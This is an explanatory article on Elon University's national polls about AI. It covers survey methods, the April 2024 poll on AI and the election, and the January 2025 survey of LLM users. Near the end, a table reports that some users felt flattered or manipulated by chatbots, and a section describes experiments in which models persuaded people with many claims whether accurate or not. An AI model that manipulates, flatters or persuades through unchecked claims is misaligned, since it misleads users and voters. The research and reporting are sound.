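# Elon University's surveys of Americans on AI use and AI in elections

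## The center and how its polls are made

The Imagining the Digital Future Center is a research center at Elon University, a private university with about 7,200 students in central North Carolina. It studies how digital technology affects people's lives, and since 2024 it has run national surveys on how Americans use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they expect from it. Many of the questions are about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

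The center began in 2000 as Imagining the Internet. In 2024 it took its present name and widened its research agenda. Elon University funds and operates it. Its director, Lee Rainie, came to Elon in 2023 after 24 years directing internet and technology research at Pew Research Center, a large U.S. polling organization, where he and his team produced more than 850 reports. Before that he was managing editor of the newsweekly *U.S. News & World Report*. This information comes from *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), the report on the center's January 2025 survey.

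Two of the surveys are joint projects with the Elon University Poll, which Jason Husser directs. Commercial firms do the interviewing.

### Polls and expert canvassings

The center also publishes collections of expert opinion, which it calls canvassings. It invites technologists, policymakers, scholars and others to answer questions about the future, often at length. Rainie describes the results as "qualitative contributions". A canvassing can turn up arguments that pollsters would not think to ask about. But there is no list of all experts from which to draw a random sample, so a percentage from a canvassing has no margin of error and describes only the people who replied.

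The two kinds of work sometimes use the same questions. In July 2025 the center asked the public a set of questions that several hundred experts had already answered about how AI will affect human abilities by 2035. According to Elon University's *Poll*, a news release on the results, the public was considerably more negative than the experts about creativity, decision-making and some other abilities, and more often answered "don't know". The public results are estimates for all U.S. adults, but the expert results depend on whom the center invited and who replied, so a margin of error can't be calculated for the gap between them either.

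A later poll, from May 2026, also grew out of a canvassing. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) presents the poll as a follow-up to the center's April 2026 report on experts' views of human resilience.

### The national surveys

The table lists the center's national AI surveys from April 2024 to October 2026.

| Field dates | Subject | Sample | Firm and source of respondents | Population |
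|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19–21, 2024 | AI and the presidential election | 1,020 adults | Ipsos, KnowledgePanel (probability panel) | U.S. adults |
| January 21–23, 2025 | Use of LLMs | 939 adults screened, 500 LLM users interviewed | SSRS, Opinion Panel (probability panel) | U.S. adults for the screening question, LLM users for the rest |
| July 17–20, 2025 | AI and human abilities by 2035 | 1,005 adults | SSRS, Opinion Panel Omnibus (probability panel) | U.S. adults |
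| May 14–18, 2026 | Purpose, agency and human bonds | 1,505 adults, 1,163 of them LLM users | "Nationally representative" in the center's words, with an oversample | U.S. adults |
| May 18–22, 2026 | AI companions | 4,268 adults interviewed, 4,031 kept, 1,000 companion users among them | YouGov, online panels (volunteers) | Internet-using adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes |
| Published October 13, 2026 | Work | Adults, with separate results for workers | "National survey" in the center's words | U.S. adults |

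In the January 2025 survey, an LLM user is anyone who says they ever use an LLM, however rarely. An oversample is a deliberately large number of interviews with a particular group. Pollsters normally weight those interviews down to the group's true share of the population when estimating results for everyone.

The companions survey is the one that clearly used volunteers. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) refer only to "online panels", but YouGov calls its panel an "opt-in panel", which people join by signing up, in the method note to a December 2025 poll, *Industry Jobs*.

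Pollsters use "representative" for a random sample, but also for a group of volunteers adjusted to match the country in age, education and other traits. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's August 2026 summary also calls the 1,000 companion users a "representative sample" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Rainie and Anderson's description of the May 14–18 survey as nationally representative therefore does not by itself establish that the sample was drawn at random. The same caution applies to the work survey reported in *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

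### How a probability panel works

A probability panel is a standing pool of people whom a polling firm has recruited at random, so the firm knows roughly what chance each person had of getting in. People can join only by invitation. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* for July 2025 contains the fullest description for any of these polls.

SSRS recruits panel members from households on the U.S. Postal Service's list of delivery addresses. A supplier, Marketing Systems Group, draws the addresses at random, leaving out known businesses. SSRS also recruits some members by dialing random prepaid cell phone numbers. Ipsos starts from the postal list too, as Rainie and Husser (2024) explain in *AI & Politics '24*.

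Ipsos gives people without internet access a free tablet and internet connection so they can take part. SSRS lets them answer by telephone, an option also open to people who have internet access but dislike online surveys. Only 30 of the 1,005 respondents in July 2025 and 2 of the 500 LLM users in January answered by telephone.

For each new survey, SSRS draws a sample from its panel, giving some groups a higher chance of selection so that the final weights vary less. It emails the chosen members a personal link, sends up to three reminders, and gives those who finish an electronic gift card. Members who did not complete high school get a larger payment to encourage them to take part.

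Weighting comes last. SSRS first computes a base weight for each respondent:

base weight = panelist weight × (N / n)

Here N is the number of panelists in the respondent's group, or stratum, and n is the number SSRS selected from it. If a stratum holds 5,000 panelists and SSRS selects 100, each selected panelist represents 50. The panelist weight comes from the panel.

Even with base weights, the sample will not quite match the country, so SSRS adjusts the weights by raking. Suppose that women under 30 are 6% of the sample and 10% of the population. SSRS multiplies their weights by 10/6 and adjusts the other combinations of age and sex in the same way. It then does the same for education, which slightly upsets the first correction, so it keeps cycling through the traits until they all match their targets. In July 2025 SSRS used thirteen targets, including region, race and ethnicity, religious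 affiliation, party, civic engagement and frequency of internet use. Weighting by internet use is useful in a poll on AI because people who are rarely online presumably use chatbots less.

Ipsos weighted the April 2024 election survey on fewer variables: gender by age, race and ethnicity, education, region, metropolitan status and household income. Party was not among them, so Ipsos did not directly correct the balance between Republicans and Democrats in the sample used to report results for each party.

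For the January 2025 survey, SSRS weighted all 939 people who answered the screening question to match U.S. adults, then used their answers to estimate the share of adults who use LLMs. It separately weighted the 500 users to represent LLM users, and every other result in the survey describes only LLM users.

### What YouGov did instead

YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so it has to build a substitute for a random sample. For the companions survey, it took a random sample of records from the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey to represent the country. It matched its 4,268 respondents to those records on gender, age, race and education, and kept 4,031. It used traits such as region and home ownership to estimate how likely each case was to belong to the census sample rather than the volunteer one, and weighted the volunteers by these estimates. It then adjusted the weights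 to match the 2024 presidential vote and combinations of gender, age, race and education. The 1,000 companion users are the members of this weighted group who said they used AI for emotional or social purposes.

The method works if volunteers resemble other people of the same age, education, vote and so on. That may be close enough to true for many political questions. It is more doubtful for questions about confiding in a chatbot, because people who sign up for online surveys may well spend more time online than people who don't.

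The population is also narrower than all U.S. adults. Elon University's announcement of the results (2026) correctly describes companion users as a share of adults who use the internet, but one table in the published topline (the list of questions with the percentage giving each answer) labels the same figures "All U.S. Adults".

### The margin of error

A random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range around a result within which the true figure would fall in 95 of 100 such samples, if luck were the only problem. For a percentage it is

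margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of the middle. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly. That is the worst case, so pollsters quote it for the whole survey.

The design effect measures how much precision a poll loses to weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance affects it more. A common way to approximate the design effect is to scale the weights to average 1 and then average their squares. If half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of 1.5, the design effect would be (0.25 + 2.25) / 2, or 1.25, and 1,000 interviews would be about as precise as 800 unweighted ones.

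For the April 2024 poll the design effect was 1.08 and n was 1,020:

1.96 × √(1.08 × 0.25 / 1,020) = 0.032, or ±3.2 points

For the LLM users of January 2025 it was 1.37, with n = 500:

1.96 × √(1.37 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.051, or ±5.1 points

Both agree with the published margins. The ±3.2 points that Rainie gives for all 939 people screened in January 2025 is harder to reproduce. The formula yields 3.2 only with a design effect of about 1, which would mean that weighting did not reduce precision. With the user sample's design effect of 1.37, the margin would be ±3.7 points. The difference is small, but it applies to the survey's best-known number, the share of adults who use LLMs.

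Some of the January questions went to only half of the users. SSRS split the 500 at random into groups of 261 and 239 and gave each group its own items, which lets a survey cover more ground without wearing people out. For the group of 261, with a design effect of 1.33, the margin is

1.96 × √(1.33 × 0.25 / 261) = 0.070, or ±7.0 points

and for the other half it is ±7.5. The charts in the report label these results simply as percentages of LLM users, and the summary quotes only the ±5.1. A reader who wants to know which answers rest on half the sample has to go to the topline. It matters most for comparisons. Two results near 50%, one from each half, need to differ by about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

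The margin of error is even larger for smaller groups. The January sample included 108 Hispanic users, for whom the margin would be about ±11 points at the same design effect. Rainie does not report results for Asian Americans because there were too few respondents.

Rainie and Husser report a margin of error of ±3.68 points for the companions survey, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. The formula for the margin assumes random selection, which this survey did not use, so the figure is accurate only to the extent that YouGov's matching and weighting compensate.

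### What the margin leaves out

Most people whom SSRS, Ipsos and similar firms invite to join a panel never do. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), which describes a similar panel, reports that 86% of the panelists sampled for a June 2026 survey responded, but that the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for the differences that a firm can measure, but not for a difference in, say, curiosity about new technology among people who are otherwise alike. The polls of April 2024 and July 2025 also excluded people who could not answer in English, whereas 27 of the January 2025 users answered in Spanish.

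Question wording and order can also influence results, over and above sampling error, as Fox News (2026) warns in the notes to one of its own voter polls. In January 2025, SSRS guarded against order effects by shuffling the items in its lists and reversing many of the answer scales at random. Shuffling does not address the effect of which answers are offered. In July 2025, respondents could say "I don't know" when asked whether AI would change the essence of being human, and 20% did. In May 2026, they had to weigh two opposing statements about AI and purpose in life, and the published shares, 64% and 36%, include no undecided respondents.

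Respondents may also not know the true answer about themselves. The January 2025 screening question asked whether they ever use "large language models", and named several. But companies have built the same models into email, word processors and social media, and Rainie notes that some people may be using them without knowing it. Someone who reads AI-written summaries in their inbox can honestly answer no. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this kind of mistake.

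## The April 2024 survey on AI and the presidential election

Rainie and Husser published the first of the national AI surveys on May 15, 2024, when Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Ipsos had done the interviews in April. In the best-known result, 78% of Americans expected abuses of AI to affect the outcome of the election.

### The make-up of the 78%

That figure combines answers about three uses of AI. Ipsos asked how likely each was to "affect the outcome of the presidential election in November". The full answers are in the topline, Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024). About 2% of respondents skipped each item.

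| Use of AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very or not at all likely | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating social media, for instance with fake accounts or bots | 37% | 36% | 9% | 16% |
| Generating fake information, videos or audio | 37% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Targeting some voters to convince them not to vote | 26% | 36% | 18% | 18% |

Rainie and Husser combined the "very likely" and "somewhat likely" answers, which gives 73%, 70% and 62% for the three uses. They then counted everyone who gave either answer for at least one use, which gives 78%. The three percentages add up to 205, so this group thought about 2.6 of the three uses likely on average (205 / 78). Most of them seem to have expected AI misuse in general rather than one particular kind. More than half of all adults thought all three uses likely to affect the outcome, but the first sentence of the Imagining the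 Digital Future Center's web report, *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024), reads as if all 78% thought so.

The question did not specify how large the effect had to be. Respondents could answer "somewhat likely" whether they thought a fake video might move a few thousand votes in a close state or thought AI might well decide the election.

The survey also did not ask whether people were worried, though most who expected abuses were probably unhappy about them. Several journalists wrote as if it had asked. In *Wide majority of Americans worry AI will be used*, a report for The Independent, Bowden wrote that 78% were "at least somewhat if not very concerned". The Washington Times (2024) called them "apprehensive". The Blaze's *Most Americans are weary of AI negatively impacting the 2024 election* described the expected effect as a "substantial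 impact". The journalists' wording is partly understandable, since the center's own headline used the word "fear". Elon University's news release, *New survey finds most Americans expect AI abuses will affect 2024 election*, used "expect" in its headline, which is closer to the question.

Respondents were much less certain when Ipsos asked more broadly how AI would help or hurt "the election process". 39% said it would hurt, 5% said help, 17% expected not much of an effect and 37% were not sure. Twice as many people expected at least one abuse to affect the outcome as expected AI to hurt the process. Bowden gives 37% as the share expecting harm, apparently confusing it with the "not sure" figure.

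The order of the questions may be part of the reason. The broad question came first, before respondents had read about bots, fake videos and efforts to keep people from voting. Only 29% had heard or read "a lot" about AI, so some respondents may have formed their expectations while reading the list. Rainie told Elon News Network, the student news organization, that he hoped the survey would draw attention to problems people might never have considered until asked.

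Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be among the 78% who expected abuses. People over 65, college-educated people and those in households earning more than $100,000 were more likely than others to expect them, while younger and poorer respondents were more often unsure. On the broad question, 49% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats expected harm. The parties differed much more on vote counting. Among Democrats, 83% were confident that votes would be accurately cast and counted, while 60% of Republicans were not.

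### Spotting fakes

Ipsos also asked people how confident they were that they could detect digitally altered or faked material, and then how confident they were that most voters could.

| Material | Confident in own ability | Not confident in own ability | Confident in most voters' ability | Not confident in most voters' ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 42% | 45% | 15% | 69% |
| Video | 38% | 47% | 15% | 69% |
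| Audio | 34% | 52% | 13% | 70% |

Men and people under 35 were more confident in themselves than women and older people were. Democrats were more confident than Republicans about video and audio, but both had similarly low opinions of other voters.

Similarly, 61% of respondents were confident that they would get accurate and trustworthy news during the election, but only 28% were confident that most voters would.

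Researchers call this kind of pattern the third-person effect, a term the sociologist W. Phillips Davison introduced in 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. He proposed that people who see a persuasive message generally expect it to influence others more than themselves, and sometimes act on that expectation. Officials who are unmoved by a pamphlet, for example, might ban it because they think it will persuade the public. Davison suggested that the effect might help explain the fear of heretical propaganda.

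Some of Davison's evidence came from two 1945 surveys by the Opinion Research Corporation, described in a passage that Monck quotes in *The Third Person Effect*. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States, but in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison asked whether people might be underestimating the effects on themselves, rather than assuming they were wrong about others. *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*, a 2023 review, covers the research that followed on this gap in perception and its consequences for behavior.

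The Elon results resemble the third-person effect but do not prove that people misjudged themselves or others. Ipsos asked about detecting fakes, not being influenced by them, and people's answers about themselves and about others could both be correct. If the 42% who trusted themselves to spot fake photos were right, and nobody else could spot them, it would still be true that most voters could not.

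Ipsos did not test whether respondents could tell real examples from fake ones. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are on average good at recognizing false news and err more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Judging news stories is different from judging doctored photos or audio, but the finding is a reason to be careful about assuming that most voters will believe anything.

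### Penalties and political bias

Respondents were asked what penalty a candidate should face if proven to have "maliciously and intentionally" altered or faked photos, videos or audio. Barring the candidate from office, or removing them after a win, was chosen by 46%, while 36% chose criminal prosecution, 12% a serious fine and 4% no penalty. Each person could choose only one answer, so the 36% leaves out anyone who favored prosecution but chose removal. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose a fine (17% vs. 8%).

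The chart in Rainie and Husser's report is headed "Punishment for AI abuse by candidates", but the question did not mention AI, so it applied equally to a candidate who doctored a photo by hand. The question also covered only candidates. In an interview for The Magazine of Elon's *Politics in the time of AI*, Rainie said he thought it possible to police candidates, party officials and well-known activists, but much harder to police anonymous trolls.

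Most people had no opinion on whether AI systems give politically biased answers. Ipsos asked whether AI answers about politics and public policy were mostly fair to, or mostly biased against, each of eight groups. For every group, between 60% and 65% of respondents said they were "not sure." That is understandable, since only 23% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot.

Among those with an opinion, views differed by party. Thirty-six percent of Republicans thought the answers were biased against Republicans, compared with 15% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to see a bias against Democrats (23% to 14%), so they may have distrusted AI in general as well as believing it was biased against their party.

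The published figures for one question are inconsistent. In the topline, 25% of all adults thought AI answers were biased against Democrats and 57% were not sure, but in the report the figures are 18% and 64%. The report is more likely to be right, because 23% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats saw this bias, and the total could reach 25% only if the share among independents were well above both.

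When asked which candidate would do better at dealing with the development of AI, 24% of respondents chose Biden, 22% chose Trump and 29% chose neither. Only a slim majority of each party chose its own candidate (55% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans).

### AI in the 2024 elections

People did use AI in all three ways that Ipsos had asked about. In January 2024, before the poll, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024) reported that the man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Later in the campaign, Trump shared AI-generated images suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her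 fans supported him. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found bot farms posing as American voters, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

The largest count of such cases is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists who study threats to information. It covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of those countries had at least one incident. Candidates and parties were behind 25% of the incidents and foreign actors behind 20%, while 46% had no known source. Penalties for candidates, which the Elon respondents strongly favored, would therefore not apply to most of the incidents.

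The panel reports that 69% of the incidents had been described as playing a harmful role, which does not show that they changed votes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a milder conclusion from a smaller collection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, such as when candidates used AI to translate their speeches. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

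Older methods were also far more common. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the U.S. election, found that only about 6% of its examples used AI. Many more took a real image or quotation out of context. The two big false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not depend on AI either.

No study has shown that AI changed the result. In written evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute said AI had not meaningfully affected the elections of 2024 because there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who saw deepfakes often agreed with them already. In a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the institute found much more viral AI disinformation in the U.S. campaign than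 in other countries' elections, but called the amount "relatively moderate".

Persuading voters is hard. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. If professional campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, a fake image from an unknown account is unlikely to do much better.

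Trackers record only the uses of AI that come to light, so they can easily miss messages in private groups. Studies based on their lists, such as *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), have the same limit. Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. Since the Elon question did not specify how large an effect it meant, it is impossible to prove the 78% wrong. They were right that people would misuse AI, but there is no good evidence that the misuse affected who won.

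### Chatbots as persuaders

Most of the 2024 cases involved fake content that people saw or heard. Chatbots can influence voters in a different way, by arguing with them, and the evidence that this works has grown since then.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025 they assigned some participants to talk with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and others to watch a 30- to 60-second video making the same case. Compared with a placebo group, the chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the video by about 14. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The comparison with the video somewhat favors the chatbots, because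 a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the AI and took more of the participant's attention than a short video.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in written conversations about British policy issues. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared. They think the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, and 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which is worrying for elections.

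When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even 1.9 points could matter in a close race if enough voters had such conversations. But the conversations took a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were in a paid study. A campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to its chatbot for that long.

The experiments were also about policies, and opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a choice between two famous candidates. However, in experiments with 14,779 British adults, described in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people more likely to take political actions such as signing a real petition with their name and email address.

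The counts from 2024 are a poor guide to the November 2026 midterm elections because they mostly cover fakes and predate the models in these experiments. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which helps countries run elections, warns in *Brave New Ballot* against treating the early evidence as a reason to be less vigilant.

### Worry without a large effect

Even if AI changed few votes in 2024, the expectation that it would affect the election may have influenced voters. When the survey came out, Husser said that voters who knew the risks might become more careful with political information, or they might lose trust in institutions and participate less in civic life.

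Simon and Altay take the second possibility seriously. People who believe AI has corrupted an election may doubt the result, especially a close one, whether or not AI played any role. The third-person effect could add to this doubt, because someone who feels safe from fakes may still think other voters were fooled. Greater caution also does harm if people already doubt too much true news. In a small German experiment that they cite, seeing deepfakes lowered people's trust in all kinds of media, even after the researchers told them the content was fake.

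Simon and Altay expect such effects to be small compared with the other causes of declining trust, and the Elon results give this some support. Members of both parties were equally likely to expect AI abuses to affect the outcome, but their confidence in the vote count differed by more than 40 points, so expectations about AI abuse can't explain that gap. Simon and Altay also say the alarm may have done some good by prompting people to prepare for abuses that then turned out to be limited.

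## The January 2025 survey of people who use language models

In January 2025, nine months after the election poll, the center asked LLM users what they do with the models, how human-like the models seem and what has gone wrong. Rainie published the results that March. Two figures became widely known: 52% of U.S. adults use LLMs, and 49% of those users consider the models smarter than themselves.

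### How the survey arrived at 52%

The 52% comes from the screening question. To find the 500 users it interviewed, SSRS asked 939 panel members whether they "ever use" large language models, "also known as LLMs or generative AI", and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and open source models as examples.

| How often they use LLMs | Share of all adults | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 5% | 10% |
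| Several times a day | 7% | 14% |
| About once a day | 5% | 10% |
| Several times a week | 10% | 18% |
| Less often | 25% | 48% |
| Not at all | 47% | |

The 52% of adults counted as users includes 25% who use an LLM less than several times a week. Only 17% of adults used one daily. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts as a user, and some people who tried it once and gave up probably do too. Rainie writes both that half of adults "use" LLMs and that they "have used" them.

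The light users make up nearly half of the people who rated the models' humor, empathy and other qualities, so they affect the rest of the survey's results too. More users said they were "not at all skilled" at using LLMs (27%) than said they were very or extremely skilled (16%).

### Who the users were and what they used LLMs for

LLM use varied most by age. Among adults under 30, 77% used them, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 28% of those 65 and older. Hispanic adults (66%) and Black adults (57%) were more likely to use them than White adults (47%). Hispanic Americans are younger on average than White Americans, so age may explain part of the gap between those two groups, but Rainie does not break the results down by race and age together.

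Income made little difference. The share of users was 53% in households earning less than $50,000, 48% in those earning $50,000 to $99,999, and 57% in those earning $100,000 or more. *Survey*, Elon University's press release on the results, describes "relatively wealthy" adults as somewhat more likely to use LLMs. That is true of the top group, but the lowest-income group had a slightly larger share of users than the middle one. Retail and service workers were as likely to use LLMs as full-time workers in general (both 62%).

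When SSRS asked users the main purpose of their LLM use, 51% chose "personal, informal learning and planning on your own", 24% work, 11% school and 9% "social kinds of encounters like casual conversation and companionship". Rainie told Elon University that personal uses' lead over work was a big surprise. Personal uses led partly because many users don't have jobs. Among those who do, the lead was smaller, 46% to 32%. The personal option was also very broad, covering anything from planning a vacation to learning about black holes.

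SSRS writes in its summary that "social enrichment and informal learning activities dominate the use of LLMs". It is right about learning, but few users named social uses as their main purpose. More had at some point used LLMs for fun (60%), for information about health (39%) or for information about news and politics (34%).

### Smarter than the user

Asked whether they think the LLMs they use are smarter than they are, 26% of users answered "a lot smarter" and 23% "a little smarter", a total of 49%. Another 18% said the LLMs were about as smart, 20% said less smart, and 14% didn't know. Women were more likely than men to say "a lot smarter" (30% vs. 20%).

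The Decoder's headline, *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, applied the 49% to all U.S. adults, though the article correctly refers to users. SSRS did not ask non-users this question. Since 52% of adults were users, about a quarter of adults are known to hold this view (0.49 × 0.52 = 0.25).

Non-users may well be less impressed by AI. In a July 2026 poll of adult citizens, YouGov found that 33% thought AI was better at thinking than the average person and 29% thought it was worse. Heavy users were more likely than others to rate it above humans.

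It is also unclear what respondents meant by "smarter". In the same YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge, but only 25% thought so for questions requiring creativity. Someone who compares their general knowledge with ChatGPT's could answer "a lot smarter" without trusting its judgment.

### Understanding, humor and jealousy

SSRS also asked people about the LLM they used most, including whether they felt that it acts like it understands them. Of those asked, 13% said much of the time, 27% some of the time, 30% "at least a small amount of the time" and 19% not at all. Rainie's summary leaves out the weakest "yes" and gives the total as 40%, while the topline includes it and gives 70%. Either is a fair way to count, but the first suggests that most users do not feel understood and the second that most do. Similarly, the share who said their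 LLM shows the capacity to think and reason is 39% without the weakest "yes" and 69% with it, and the share who said it makes moral judgments is 25% or 43%.

For other traits, users could only answer yes, no or don't know. The questions began "does this LLM ever seem to", and SSRS asked only half the sample some of them.

| "Does this LLM ever seem to…" | Yes | No | Don't know | Users asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
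| Act in a confident way | 57% | 29% | 14% | 500 |
| Act like a good colleague to work with | 45% | 32% | 22% | 261 |
| Show a sense of humor | 32% | 52% | 17% | 500 |
| Cheer you up | 25% | 56% | 19% | 261 |
| Express hope | 24% | 54% | 21% | 500 |
| Express empathy | 22% | 54% | 23% | 239 |
| Respond sarcastically | 17% | 64% | 19% | 239 |
| Express sadness | 11% | 72% | 18% | 500 |
| Respond in a jealous way | 7% | 81% | 12% | 500 |

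Confidence was the only one of these traits to get a "yes" from a majority, even though the word "ever" in the question meant that a single instance was enough.

### Behavior and minds

These questions are about how a chatbot behaves rather than whether it has a mind. If a user mentions a death in the family and the chatbot replies that it is sorry to hear that, the user can truthfully say that it seems to express sadness or empathy while believing that it feels nothing.

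For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming surveyed 410 U.S. adults in the summer of 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly has none) to 100 (clearly has some). The median rating was 6, and 43% chose 1. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, averaged 59 out of 100, and the ten related to feelings, such as happiness, hope and guilt, averaged 12.

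The participants were volunteers from an online research platform, and their ratings can't be converted into yes-or-no percentages like the Elon survey's. But the ratings suggest that people can find a chatbot highly intelligent without thinking it feels much, and that many of the 24% who said their LLM seems to express hope would not say it actually hopes for anything.

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether these beliefs affect what people do. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their guess after seeing an answer they thought came from ChatGPT. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right only 62% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were more likely to switch to the answer they were shown, and people who thought it had more feelings were slightly less likely to. If the same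 is true elsewhere, the 49% who think LLMs are smarter than themselves may be more likely to accept wrong answers than the smaller numbers who see empathy or humor in them.

How people describe a chatbot's mind also depends heavily on how researchers ask. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a five-point scale, 75% rated it as conscious and 78% as empathetic. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness and 5.5% mentioned empathy. They wrote more about the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied. The Elon survey also gave respondents a list of traits, so it is unknown how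 many would have mentioned empathy or jealousy unprompted.

In the Elon survey, 40% of users thought it likely that LLMs would "develop their own identity and goals" in the next decade, and 42% thought it unlikely. This was the closest the survey came to asking about minds. Among users, 38% expected LLMs to form deep relationships with humans, and 63% expected them to cause social isolation by replacing human communication.

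### People who talk to LLMs aloud

SSRS asked users how often they have spoken conversations with an LLM that answers aloud in a lifelike voice. Sixty-five percent had done so at least once, and 34% did so at least several times a week. Rainie compares this 34% with the 35% who never have such conversations.

| | Regular talkers | Never talk aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Use LLMs at least several times a week | 84% | 33% |
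| Use LLMs for information about health | 58% | 21% |
| Use LLMs for news and political information | 55% | 12% |
| Use LLMs to write or check computer code | 47% | 10% |
| Satisfied with LLMs' accuracy | 75% | 56% |
| Feel their main LLM acts like it understands them | 82% | 53% |

The last row must use the broad definition of understanding, which gives 70% for all users. The two groups shown would alone contribute 46 points to the total (0.34 × 82 + 0.35 × 53), more than the 40% in the summary.

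The survey doesn't establish that talking aloud to LLMs makes people feel understood. People who already feel understood may be more inclined to talk, and SSRS interviewed each person only once, so the survey can't show which came first. Regular talkers also use LLMs more in general, and are especially likely to be aged 18 to 34, have lower incomes and have no education beyond high school. Any of these differences could affect how they see the models, and Rainie compares the two groups without adjusting for age, education or amount of use.

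Some of the people who regularly talk aloud to an LLM may simply tend to say yes to more questions. They were more likely than people who never talk aloud to say that their LLM cheers them up and has a sense of humor, but also that it embarrasses them and responds angrily or jealously. In addition, 16% of them said they used LLMs less than several times a week, even though they had also said they talked to one at least that often. Perhaps these people answered carelessly, or counted a voice assistant such as Siri in one question and not in the other.

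The 65% looks too high. In the *Epoch AI / Ipsos National AI Usage Survey* (2026), a March 2026 poll that also used a probability panel, only 15% of people who had used an AI service in the past week said they had ever had a voice conversation with one. The format explains some of the gap. Ipsos had people tick items on a list, and they evidently missed some, since only 75% ticked that they had ever typed a question or prompt. But missed items alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since the Elon sample included many people who rarely used LLMs.

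### Bad experiences

Most users (76%) were satisfied with how LLMs perform, and 54% said that LLMs had improved their productivity, while 4% said LLMs had worsened it. But many reported bad experiences. SSRS asked each half of the sample about five such experiences, and users could answer "a lot of times", "sometimes", "not very often" or no.

| "Have you ever experienced these things when you used LLMs?" | Any "yes" | A lot of times or sometimes | Not very often |
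|---|---|---|---|
| Felt lazy or that they were taking a too-easy shortcut | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Felt like they were cheating | 35% | 17% | 18% |
| Felt frustrated or confused | 35% | 17% | 18% |
| Felt they were becoming too dependent on the LLM | 33% | 16% | 17% |
| Made a significant mistake or bad decision because of wrong information | 23% | 11% | 13% |
| Felt flattered | 23% | 12% | 11% |
| Compromised their privacy | 21% | 14% | 7% |
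| Felt manipulated by the LLM | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Hurt their emotional or physical health | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Embarrassed themselves in a shameful way | 14% | 4% | 10% |

The middle column adds two rounded figures from the topline, so it may be off by a point.

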